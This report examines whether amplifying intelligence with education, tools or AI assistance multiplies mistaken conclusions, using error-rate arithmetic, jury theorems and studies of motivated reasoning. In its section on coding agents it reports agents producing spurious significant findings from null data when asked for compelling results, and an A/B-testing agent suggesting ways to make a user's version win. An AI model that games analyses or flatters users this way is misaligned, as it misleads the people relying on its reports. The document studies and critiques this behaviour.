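# Does amplifying intelligence speed up mistaken conclusions as well as useful work?

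## The argument that more intelligence also means more mistakes

Intelligence amplification is any method that increases what a person can do by thinking. Some methods change the person, as education does and as drugs or genetic selection might. Others give the person tools, from pencil and paper to an AI system that drafts a legal brief. Most people who write about the subject expect it to do good. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, who make the typical claim that society would solve many of its pressing problems more readily if its members were smarter, wiser or more creative. The essay's author questions this, noting that the great majority of the global catastrophes scholars worry about would come, to some degree, from technology that clever people made.

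Someone who reaches more conclusions in a day will also reach more false ones, unless their error rate falls. People disagree about whether amplifying intelligence lowers that rate.

### The argument and the reply

The pessimist's argument has four steps.

1. Amplification speeds up the forming of conclusions.
2. Some of those conclusions are false.
3. Nothing guarantees that checking speeds up by as much.
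4. So false beliefs may form and spread faster.

Step 1 is nearly true by the definition of "amplification", and step 2 holds for anyone who can make mistakes, so the argument depends mainly on step 3. One reason to believe step 3 comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) The essay predicts that amplification would most speed up activities where progress depends on difficult ideas. Gains should be smaller where progress depends on legwork, money, regulatory approval or the passage of time. The essay therefore expects amplification to speed up research into more powerful AI systems more than it speeds up their regulation.

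The same reasoning applies to forming and checking hypotheses. A chemist who was twice as intelligent might think of twice as many hypotheses in the same time, but the reaction would still take a week to run. However, the essay lists every worry its writer could think of, and the writer warns that they do not believe many of these worries as stated.

The optimist's reply also takes four steps.

1. The ability that produces conclusions also finds inconsistencies, tests claims and corrects them.
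2. So amplification speeds up checking too.
3. An abler thinker drops some false ideas before they become conclusions, and catches others soon after.
4. So false beliefs may become rarer, even while conclusions multiply.

Step 2 is the weak point, because people who are able to check a belief don't always do it. They have to want to check, they have to check their own beliefs as well as their opponents', and they may need evidence they can't get by thinking.

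### More errors, a larger share of errors, more harm

The pessimist and the optimist can both be right, because their conclusions concern different quantities. Suppose an analyst writes 100 reports a year and gets 10 of them wrong. With a better tool, she writes 300 and gets 15 wrong. Her error count, the number of false conclusions in a given period, has risen by half, but her error share, the fraction of conclusions that are false, has fallen from 10% to 5%.

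The harm she does also depends on what the 15 wrong reports are about, who acts on them, and how long the errors go unnoticed. It can grow even if the number and share of wrong reports stay the same. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. Little goes wrong if the child also gains an adult's self-control, but without it the result is a disaster, even though the child's judgement is no worse than it was the day before.

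Another possible harm described in the essay is that an early group of amplified people might form a close community, make the same mistakes, and be unusually good at persuading everyone else. Mistakes shared by several people or systems are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weak evidence of truth. For example, ten experts who all trust the same bad dataset provide about as much evidence as one.

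A person who says that more intelligence leads to more mistakes could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others. The claim that harm rises is the easiest to make plausible. The claim that the share of errors rises is the hardest, because it requires people to get worse at reasoning or to take on questions too hard for their new abilities.

### Changing people and giving them tools

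*Intelligence augmentation* (1994), an annotated reading list, groups early education, machines, drugs and genetic tampering under one heading, and says the drugs don't seem to work yet. It helps to consider machines separately from the other three when asking about error.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, saw little hope in finding or breeding cleverer people. Intelligence tests turned up few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared the search for a great mind to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves, when what was wanted was the steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal and muscles that supply about a tenth of one, a ratio of ten thousand to one. An intelligence amplifier with that ratio would turn an IQ of 100 into an IQ of a million. Time's *Science* column put the idea to its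 readers with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the muscle power of the driver. (A bulldozer also goes wherever the driver points it.)

Ashby wanted to amplify selection. He thought producing ideas was easy. A child doodling at random will sooner or later write down that cos²x + sin²x = 1. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce an equation of that length more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will just as readily write that the sum is 2. When he learns some mathematics, he stops writing the false equation and becomes "not more but less productive".

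A small selection can set off a large one. In Ashby's example, a man hesitates between two plumbers and picks Green, a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). The machine Ashby had in mind works the same way. The designer sets conditions, for instance that fewer than 100,000 people are unemployed, that violent crimes stay under ten a week, and that every family has at least £500 a year. The machine then tries arrangements one after another, from a random source if need be, and rejects each one until it finds one that meets them all.

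An amplifier of this kind discards wrong answers, which puts Ashby with the optimists. He saw that discarding them could take too long, and he devoted the second half of the paper to that problem. Suppose an answer has *n* components, each with *k* possible values. If only the whole answer can be tested, there are *k* to the power *n* candidates to check, compared with *k* times *n* if each component can be tested separately. With a thousand components and a hundred values each, testing whole answers means searching 100 to the power 1,000 candidates, which is hopeless at any speed. Testing each component separately reduces that to 100,000 checks, which take a little over a day at one per second. Whether checking can keep up therefore depends heavily on whether the answer can be divided into parts that can be tested separately.

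Ashby did not discuss mistakes in the conditions themselves. If the designer leaves out a necessary fourth condition, the machine will settle on an arrangement that meets the other three, and nothing in its workings will reveal the omission. For example, the arrangement might greatly lower the crime figure by imposing a permanent curfew.

Six years later the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, adopted Ashby's term with some reluctance. He thought of the whole system as becoming more intelligent, meaning a person together with the language, artifacts and methods in which that person has trained, and did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. To show how much the artifacts matter, his group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, and Engelbart guessed that a civilisation with only brick-pencils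 would have learned and produced less.

Engelbart defined the gain he wanted as a mixture of faster and better comprehension, faster and better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. That definition doesn't guarantee that speed and quality improve together. But some of the tools he imagined are clearly meant to catch errors. His fictional architect designs a building on a screen, asks about glare, and learns that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Another imagined user links each statement in an argument to the statements it rests on, so that a reader can trace it back to its premises. A reader who found a false premise could also follow the links forward to every statement that depends on it.

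The kind of amplification matters for step 3 of the pessimist's argument. When a person's own intelligence is amplified, the same mind forms and checks conclusions, and there is at least some reason to expect the two abilities to improve together. Tools can separate them, because a machine can draft conclusions without checking them, or check them without drafting them. The balance then depends on which tools people build and use. AI assistance, the use of an AI system to produce, check or explain conclusions that a person then relies on, can strengthen either the forming or the checking.

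Increasing human intelligence raises a similar problem. *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses large increases, of 30 to 50 IQ points. Its writer would like "intelligence" to include wisdom and good judgement, but in practice uses it to mean IQ, because a trait that nobody can easily measure is hard to increase. If wisdom doesn't increase too, people could gain ability without the judgement to use it well, like the strong three-year-old.

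### Would smarter people fool themselves less?

*Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation* (Roko, 2009), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer, started a long argument about this and drew 244 comments. Roko claimed that raising the average voter's intelligence by about one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, would lead to much better political decisions. The main example was American support for corn ethanol. Roko thought that voters who could follow a simple calculation of how little sunlight corn turns into fuel would have ended the policy, whereas actual voters responded to "support our local farmers!"

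One commenter replied that most people can follow such arguments, but that many aren't interested and others look only for arguments that support what they already think. Another suspected that a more intelligent population would only build a more complex society, with more complicated problems and a greater chance of catastrophe. This claim is about harm and doesn't address what share of conclusions are mistaken.

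The first of those replies describes what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. The closely related myside bias is the habit of judging evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure is wrong about one time in ten.

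Much of the discussion then turned to self-deception. One side argued that natural selection gave people mechanisms for fooling themselves, and that these mechanisms suit the intelligence people have now. On this view, raising intelligence artificially will make the mechanisms work worse, much as breathing in soot makes lungs work worse, so people should deceive themselves less and see more clearly.

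An opponent answered that, by this logic, shaving one's head ought to harm one's eyesight. The parody fails because hair has nothing to do with seeing, while intelligence very likely has something to do with fooling oneself. A better objection is that intelligence might make self-deception worse, because smarter people might be more skilled at defending beliefs they came to for poor reasons. One commenter suspected that verbal intelligence had evolved for deceiving others, since hunting and gathering don't need much of it. The reply was that people must then have evolved better lie detection as well. But people would use it on others, and perhaps mostly on those they already distrust. The defender of the evolutionary argument eventually conceded that the effect could go either way and that everyone should look at the evidence, which seems right, since this kind of evolutionary reasoning can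 make either answer sound natural.

The defender's fallback was that even if some individuals got better at fooling themselves, a large group whose cherished falsehoods were random would still come to hold truer beliefs on average as its average intelligence rose. The reply was that cherished falsehoods are not random, since people pick them up from their neighbours and some are common to nearly all of humanity.

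That reply is correct that a clever group can agree and still be wrong, since voting or averaging tends to cancel scattered errors but not shared ones. It doesn't show that more intelligence leaves the shared errors in place, let alone adds to them. That would require evidence that abler people are no better at noticing what everyone around them gets wrong.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that strategic competence seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence, and that amplification might only create more and harder strategic problems. The commenter pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are doing anything about the risk that AI destroys humanity. Ten years earlier, one could have explained this by saying they had never thought about AI, but the commenter thought this was no longer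 true. This inaction is evidence of poor strategic competence only to someone who already agrees about the risk. Some of those people may have looked at the arguments and found them unconvincing, and others may agree but think they have nothing to contribute.

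## How to measure whether errors grow faster than useful work

The analyst in the earlier example wrote more wrong reports with her new tool, but a smaller share of her reports were wrong. Once other people act on her reports, the stock of errors also matters. This is the number of false conclusions that people believe or rely on at a given moment. It depends on how fast new mistakes arrive, which the error count measures, and on how long they go uncorrected.

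Simple arithmetic links all three measures to things a new tool might change, such as how many ideas people test, how good those ideas are, how many ways people analyse each one, and how quickly they find mistakes.

### The share of findings that are true

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) treated a scientific field as a collection of true and false hypotheses and calculated what fraction of its positive results would be true. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. If its studies detect 80% of the true ones (a power of 0.8) and 5% of the false ones pass by chance (a false-positive rate of 0.05), the studies will produce 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of the 125 findings will be true.

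In Ioannidis's notation, *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses (here 1/9), 1 − β is the power, and α is the false-positive rate. The general formula is:

share true = (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

Now suppose a new tool lets the field test 3,000 hypotheses of the same quality. The field then announces 240 true findings and 135 false ones. Errors and useful work have both tripled, so 64% of the announced findings are still true. The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in the formula, so testing more hypotheses of the same quality with the same methods can't change the error share.

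Errors can grow faster than useful work when a tool changes how people do the work. Suppose the tool also makes it easy to analyse the data in five ways and report any positive result. If the five analyses are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The original 1,000 hypotheses now yield about 204 false findings. With power held at 0.8 for simplicity, about 28% of findings are true.

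Holding power fixed understates the tool's performance a little, because a true effect also gets five chances to show up. Ioannidis's formula for several independent studies of the same question accounts for this and gives a share of 33%. Five analyses of one dataset aren't independent, so the real damage is probably smaller, but the direction is clear enough.

Making tests easier to run also encourages people to test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. If the field adds 2,000 hypotheses of which only 2% are true, it gets 32 more true findings and 98 more false ones, which brings the totals to 112 true and 143 false. True findings have grown 1.4-fold and false ones 3.2-fold, although each test is as good as before. Ioannidis gives an extreme case, a search through 100,000 gene variants of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a power of 0.6, a result that barely reaches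 significance has about a 0.12% chance of being true.

His model also has a term for bias, *u*, the fraction of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. In the 1,000-hypothesis example, a bias of 10% reduces the share of true findings from 64% to 39%. More powerful studies can't fully fix this. Even if the studies never missed a true effect and chance never produced a false one, the share would be *R*/(*R* + *u*), or 53% here. A team that gets better at statistics but keeps reporting what it hoped to find can't exceed that share.

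Researchers disagree about how far to trust the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, because under the model even the best studies can provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any significance threshold, and that the share of findings that are true in his own examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of study. The dispute is mostly about which numbers to put into the formula. It affects whether "most" findings are false, but has less bearing on whether the share of false findings rises or falls when a tool changes one of the inputs.

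*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses a different objection, to sorting hypotheses into true and false. Real effects come in all sizes, so a field can change its share of errors just by changing how small an effect must be to count as zero. A comparison of the periods before and after a new tool therefore needs the same threshold for both, chosen in advance.

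Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication raises the share of findings that are true. If the field retests each of its 125 findings in a new study of the same quality and keeps only those that replicate, 64 true findings and about two false ones remain, so 97% are true. This requires 125 extra studies and discards 16 true findings. Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of 600 reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

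### How many errors are in circulation

The stock of errors equals the inflow of errors multiplied by the average time until someone corrects them. If the field publishes 45 false findings a month and each lasts 12 months, 540 are in circulation at any time. If the inflow triples to 135, the average correction time must fall to 4 months to keep the stock at 540.

| What changes | False findings a month | Error share | Months until correction | Stock of errors |
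|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 36% | 12 | 540 |
| Three times as many tests | 135 | 36% | 12 | 1,620 |
| Three times as many tests, much faster correction | 135 | 36% | 3 | 405 |
| Five analyses per hypothesis, power held at 0.8 | 204 | 72% | 12 | about 2,400 |
| Three times as many tests, every finding replicated first | 7 | 3% | 12 | 81 |

In the third row, the error count has tripled, the share is unchanged, and the stock has fallen by a quarter. The last row is better than the first on every measure. The field still publishes 192 true findings a month instead of 80, but it has to run 375 replications a month.

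The stock of errors also responds slowly. When new errors triple from 45 to 135 a month, the field still loses only 45 a month for the first year, because each error lasts 12 months and the ones disappearing date from before the change. The stock grows by 90 a month for a year before it levels off, so an observer who looks after six weeks will see little of that increase.

Averages can hide errors that are never corrected. If one in ten false findings is never corrected, 4.5 of every month's 45 remain permanently, and the number of uncorrected findings keeps growing. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, call these "zombie findings".

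The two neuroscientists expect generative AI to increase the stock of spurious findings because it speeds up their production, and they think correction won't keep pace because it needs independent data, independent teams and human scrutiny. In their illustration, a researcher who runs ten analyses a day has an even chance of a spurious success in less than four days, while the published result takes years to fade. They acknowledge that the shape of that decline is an assumption. The claim that correction won't speed up much is also an assumption, and it will be wrong wherever AI makes independent checks easy.

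### Why polish adds no evidence

Ioannidis's formula is about statistical tests. *Phantom Evidence* extends the reasoning to anything that people judge by how convincing it looks, including an image, an essay or a proof. Its central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true claim would look convincing divided by the chance that a false one would. Multiplying the initial odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16. The odds become 16 to 9, which is again a 64% chance of being true.

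Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the top of this fraction is usually near 1, since sound work nearly always looks convincing. The fraction then depends almost entirely on the bottom, the chance that a false claim looks convincing. That chance used to be low partly because a convincing fake took a lot of work. Developers train generative AI to produce output that people find plausible, which raises the chance towards 1. If the top and bottom become equal, looking convincing is no evidence that a claim is true. If 10% of a field's hypotheses are true, 10% of its published findings will then be true.

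The main example is the use of AI image generators to reconstruct, from a brain scan, what someone was looking at. Suppose people judge a reconstruction by how realistic it looks. A genuine one might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, because the generator makes realistic pictures whatever the brain is doing. The ratio of these pass rates is 1.06. Now suppose the same reconstructions are tested on whether they can be used to identify the right picture among 100 candidates. A genuine one might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. If 10% of all reconstructions are genuine, then about 10.5% of those that pass the first test are genuine, compared with 91% of those that pass the second.

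These percentages are hypothetical, chosen to show the size of the effect. The paper also cites a real case. Reconstructions scored about 75% on a two-way identification test, where chance is 50%, when the test measured similarity with the same image features used to build them. On an independent measure, they did little better than chance. The paper discloses that this result comes from its authors' own reanalysis of another group's study, which no journal had yet accepted.

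"Phantom evidence" refers to the gap between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they actually have. Suppose an observer sees a striking hit and assumes chance would produce it one time in a million, because there are a million possible outputs. Suppose also that the system actually produces only about 50 kinds of output, so it gets a convincing hit by chance one time in 50. If genuine work looks convincing 90% of the time, the true likelihood ratio is 45, not the 900,000 the observer believed. If the researcher also made 20 attempts and showed only the best, the chance of a spurious hit rises to about one in three, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

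The argument about polish relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Information about the world enters a study through the data. The researcher turns the data into a figure or a paper, and a reader judges the result. Each step can lose information about the world, but neither can add any. A sharper image, more fluent prose or a favourable grade from an AI judge that sees only the finished product therefore can't make the evidence stronger than the data allow.

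The theorem sets an upper limit, and most work falls well short of it. A clumsy analyst misses much of the information in the data, which a better one can recover without collecting more. An analyst who runs another experiment or consults an outside source adds information, which the theorem doesn't rule out. So the argument is strong against amplified presentation but much weaker against amplified analysis or observation.

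Several other assumptions are open to challenge, and the paper acknowledges some of the challenges. The top of the fraction, the chance that a true claim passes, isn't always near 1, because many studies in psychology and neuroscience have low power. A stricter test also lowers that chance, along with the chance that a false claim passes. The size of the phantom depends on what the audience naively assumes, and a competent reviewer never assumed one in a million. The paper's main weakness for this report's question is that it doesn't measure how far generative AI has raised the bottom of the fraction in science as a whole. It cites a study in which reviewers mistook 32% of AI-written abstracts for real ones, but that study tested whether reviewers could tell who wrote an abstract, and an AI-written abstract can still be true.

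The proposed remedy is to measure the denominator, the rate at which the method reports an effect that isn't there, by using a negative control, a test run where the effect is known to be absent. A researcher might shuffle the labels on the brain scans so that no scan matches its picture, then count how many convincing reconstructions still appear. The control has to go through the whole procedure, including any habit of trying several analyses and keeping the best. A control that tests only the image generator will underestimate the error rate. Sometimes a good control is impossible to build because the effect can't be removed without changing something else.

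### What AI agents find in data with nothing in it

Several groups have run negative controls on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. A single honest test would report a significant result 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate of the four was 98%.

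By the earlier arithmetic, about 15 independent tries would produce a false-positive rate of 54%, about 41 would produce 88%, and about 76 would produce 98%. In Ioannidis's model, a field with a false-positive rate of 98% and perfect power would report 100 true findings and 882 false ones, so its findings would be about as likely to be true as its untested hypotheses.

But the request for something compelling matters a lot. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an older agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets. They then shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and asked again. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). On the shuffled data its average answers ranged from 7 to 32, so it mostly said no, even though it was sometimes told to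 expect a yes. When it did say yes, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value, the measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect.

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" wasn't well supported on 6 of the 11 datasets. On five of those six, the agent's average answer on the real data was already no, so the risk is to a user who runs the agent once and gets one of the occasional yeses, which were possible on every dataset. Asking the AI how sure it is won't help much. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer, but on the shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the other runs' results.

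Other evidence is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the agents started with marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators complained that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, and a wrong negative result is also an error. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling Claude Code to look for results showing that immigration reduces support for social policies changed its written verdicts but not its estimates. The same runs could therefore have different error rates depending on whether errors are counted in the estimates or the verdicts.

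So a false-positive rate depends on the request as well as the agent. In ordinary use, many requests favor a positive result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports on agents that help a company run A/B tests, in which different groups of users see different versions of a product. Experimenters want their version to win, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to make that happen, such as removing the readings from bad days. This is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Before the company used agents, searching for a winning comparison took hours of an analyst's time, which limited how much anyone searched. Now another comparison takes almost no time. The company has begun to audit finished sessions for this kind of searching.

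Software engineers have an advantage here because they can see when a program fails its tests. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that an agent analysing biological data usually has no such test, since it can't run another laboratory experiment. The paper proposes using agents mainly to try to refute hypotheses.

Agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because someone can reset an agent and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's *p*-values, rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data and recording how much more often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. One agent, GPT-6-Luna, chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. By Bayes's rule, a reported *p*-value of 0.03 with that multiplier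 should be about 0.07, which most journals would not call significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate back to nearly 5%. The correction doesn't cover a person who keeps changing the prompt until the answer looks good, because researchers can't reset and rerun that person.

### An audit of one team

The same questions apply to a team that runs no statistical tests. Suppose such a team reaches 40 conclusions a month, of which 10% are wrong. Its checks catch half of the wrong ones and never reject a right one, so it releases 2 wrong conclusions and 36 right ones.

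With an AI assistant, the team reaches 100 conclusions a month, and only 8% are wrong. But the team still has time to check only 40 properly, and a proper check still catches half the errors in the conclusions checked. If the team picks the 40 at random, it catches a fifth of all the errors, so it now releases 6.4 wrong conclusions a month and 92 right ones.

| | Before | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
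| Conclusions a month | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong before checking | 4 (10%) | 8 (8%) |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong conclusions released | 2 | 6.4 |
| Right conclusions released | 36 | 92 |
| Error share after checking | 5.3% | 6.5% |

Wrong releases have grown 3.2-fold and right ones 2.6-fold, so errors have grown faster than useful work, even though the assistant made the team's raw work more accurate. The cause is verification capacity, the number of conclusions that the available people and tools can properly check in a given time. For science as a whole, Ma (2026) states in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the resources needed to check one piece of work, multiplied by the number of pieces, must stay within what the community has.

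To restore the old error share, the team must catch about 36% of its errors, which means checking about 72 conclusions a month instead of 40. Restoring the old count of 2 wrong releases would require better checks, because the team would have to catch 75% of its errors. With its current checks, it would catch only half the errors and release 4 wrong conclusions even if it checked all 100. The team could also choose more carefully what to check. If the riskiest 40 conclusions contained 80% of the errors, checking just those would catch 40% of all errors, which is enough to restore the old share.

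Whether the team should worry about the extra errors depends on what the conclusions are for. Someone choosing film recommendations would accept 4.4 more wrong answers a month to get 56 more right ones, but a hospital pharmacy might not.

The team probably can't tell whether its raw error rate has dropped from 10% to 8%. To detect that difference reliably (at a 5% significance level and with 80% power), it would have to audit about 3,200 conclusions from before the change and another 3,200 from after it. At 40 conclusions a month, the first group alone would take more than six years to collect. Bigger differences require far fewer audits, but even telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 in each group, so auditing a few dozen conclusions provides very little evidence of a small improvement.

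Measuring the checks is easier. The team can slip known errors into the work and count how many its reviewers catch. About 40 planted errors in each period are enough to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 20%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee because nobody has a list of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Still, the problem in this example was the catch rate, which a small team can measure.

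All of this depends on the auditors being able to recognise a wrong conclusion. If they use the same assistant that produced it, they may make the same mistake.

### When many reasoners correct each other

Asking more people or machines and going with the majority seems a natural way to deal with errors. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about when this works. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

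Under Condorcet's jury theorem, amplification can make a group much more accurate by modestly improving each member's judgment, if the improvement takes them from being right less than half the time to more than half. If 101 independent voters are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, which is much worse than a single voter. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

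Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot, or even complete isolation, doesn't provide it. People who have never met may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. Such common causes produce correlated errors, but the theorem assumes that errors are uncorrelated.

One way to repair the theorem is to consider each kind of situation the voters might face separately. When the evidence misleads everyone in the same way, the remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But each voter may also be right less than half the time, in which case a bigger group does worse. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence.

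Suppose the evidence is good on 80% of questions, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter's average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 101 independent voters gets nearly all of the good questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more voters won't help. If each voter were right 60% of the time on every question, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

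Making voters more accurate on the good questions, which the majority already gets right, doesn't help the group either. If amplification raises their accuracy on those questions from 70% to 90%, each individual improves but the group stays at 80%. The group does better only if people become more than 50% accurate on the questions where the evidence misleads them. The level of agreement is also a poor guide to whether the group is right. Before the improvement, the typical majority is about 70 to 30 when the group is right and about 80 to 20 when it's wrong.

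In one measured example, nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (Kohli 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

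Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more similar judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the same formula for a gallery of successful results from one system. If the results have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them carry about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

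When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. Using models from different companies made little difference. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Elaborate ways of weighting the votes didn't help much, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap.

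The exact figures call for some caution. The models were current in 2025, and newer ones may err differently. Many of the questions are ambiguous enough that the human annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions. On another test with more definite answers, the correlation was just as high, but the panel was right 93% of the time and the shortfall was only about 7 percentage points. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators was worth more than the AI panel, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and uses ten labels per question, while the AI panel had nine.

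The team with the AI assistant can use the formula to estimate roughly how much a second AI opinion would add. Two systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 count as 1.4 independent reviewers. A pair as similar as the Claude and Gemini models in the study counts as 1.25.

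## Whether more capable people reason with less bias

Psychologists and political scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether more capable people reason with less bias, mostly by comparing how people of different ability judge political claims. More capable people usually judge these claims more accurately, but they seem to favour their own side about as much as anyone else does. The famous finding that they favour it more hasn't replicated reliably.

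### Ability as ammunition

The science writer Michael Shermer argues that smart people believe weird things because they are good at defending beliefs they first adopted for bad reasons. Taber and Lodge (2006) similarly predicted in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that politically knowledgeable people would be more biased than others because they have more "ammunition" against unwelcome facts.

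The two political scientists ran experiments with 126 and then 136 students at Stony Brook University. In one task, a student chose which eight of 16 hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action to read. Labels showed which organisation had supplied each argument, so the student knew which side it took before reading it. In another task, the student rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. The researchers repeatedly told the students to be fair and warned them that they would have to explain the issue to others.

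In one study, students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, looked for reasons to reject the others, and preferred to read what they already agreed with. After reading, many held their original opinions more strongly. This happened most among students who started with the strongest feelings and those who scored highest on a 17-question test of political knowledge.

That test included questions such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. It measured how much students knew about politics, not how well they could reason. The experiments also couldn't count errors, because nobody can mark an opinion on affirmative action right or wrong. Still, it's hard to see how the same balanced set of arguments could justify both sides in becoming more certain.

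A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, drew a practical warning from these results in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). Someone who has learned a list of biases can use it as what he calls a "Fully General Counterargument", accusing any opponent of bias without finding a flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time, then hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself as well. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time. An acquaintance cited the overconfidence of experts as a reason to ignore their forecasts, then made a complicated and doubtful forecast of his own.

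These are anecdotes about an unusual kind of knowledge. When LessWrong readers later discussed the post, one agreed that it was easy to think of biases to accuse an opponent of, but struggled to imagine misusing an understanding of mathematics in the same way.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment on the subject suggests that people can be selective even with arithmetic. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013) gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and the average score was 3.7. Some questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5.

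Each participant then saw the results of one fictional study. In one version, researchers had tested a cream for skin rashes, with these results (the participants didn't see the last column):

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298, or 74.8% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128, or 83.6% |

A smaller percentage of people got better with the cream than without it. If the people who used it had recovered at the same rate as the others, about 249 of them would have got better instead of 223. Most people take one of two shortcuts that suggest the cream works. Some notice that far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), but most of the people who did without the cream also got better. Others notice that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), but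 they overlook that more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't.

Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers showed the cream working. They also used those numbers in two versions about gun control, where the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four versions.

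Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing. In the skin-cream versions, even those in the top half for numeracy were right only 48% of the time, but the top tenth were right 75% of the time. In the gun-control versions, the top tenth were right only 57% of the time.

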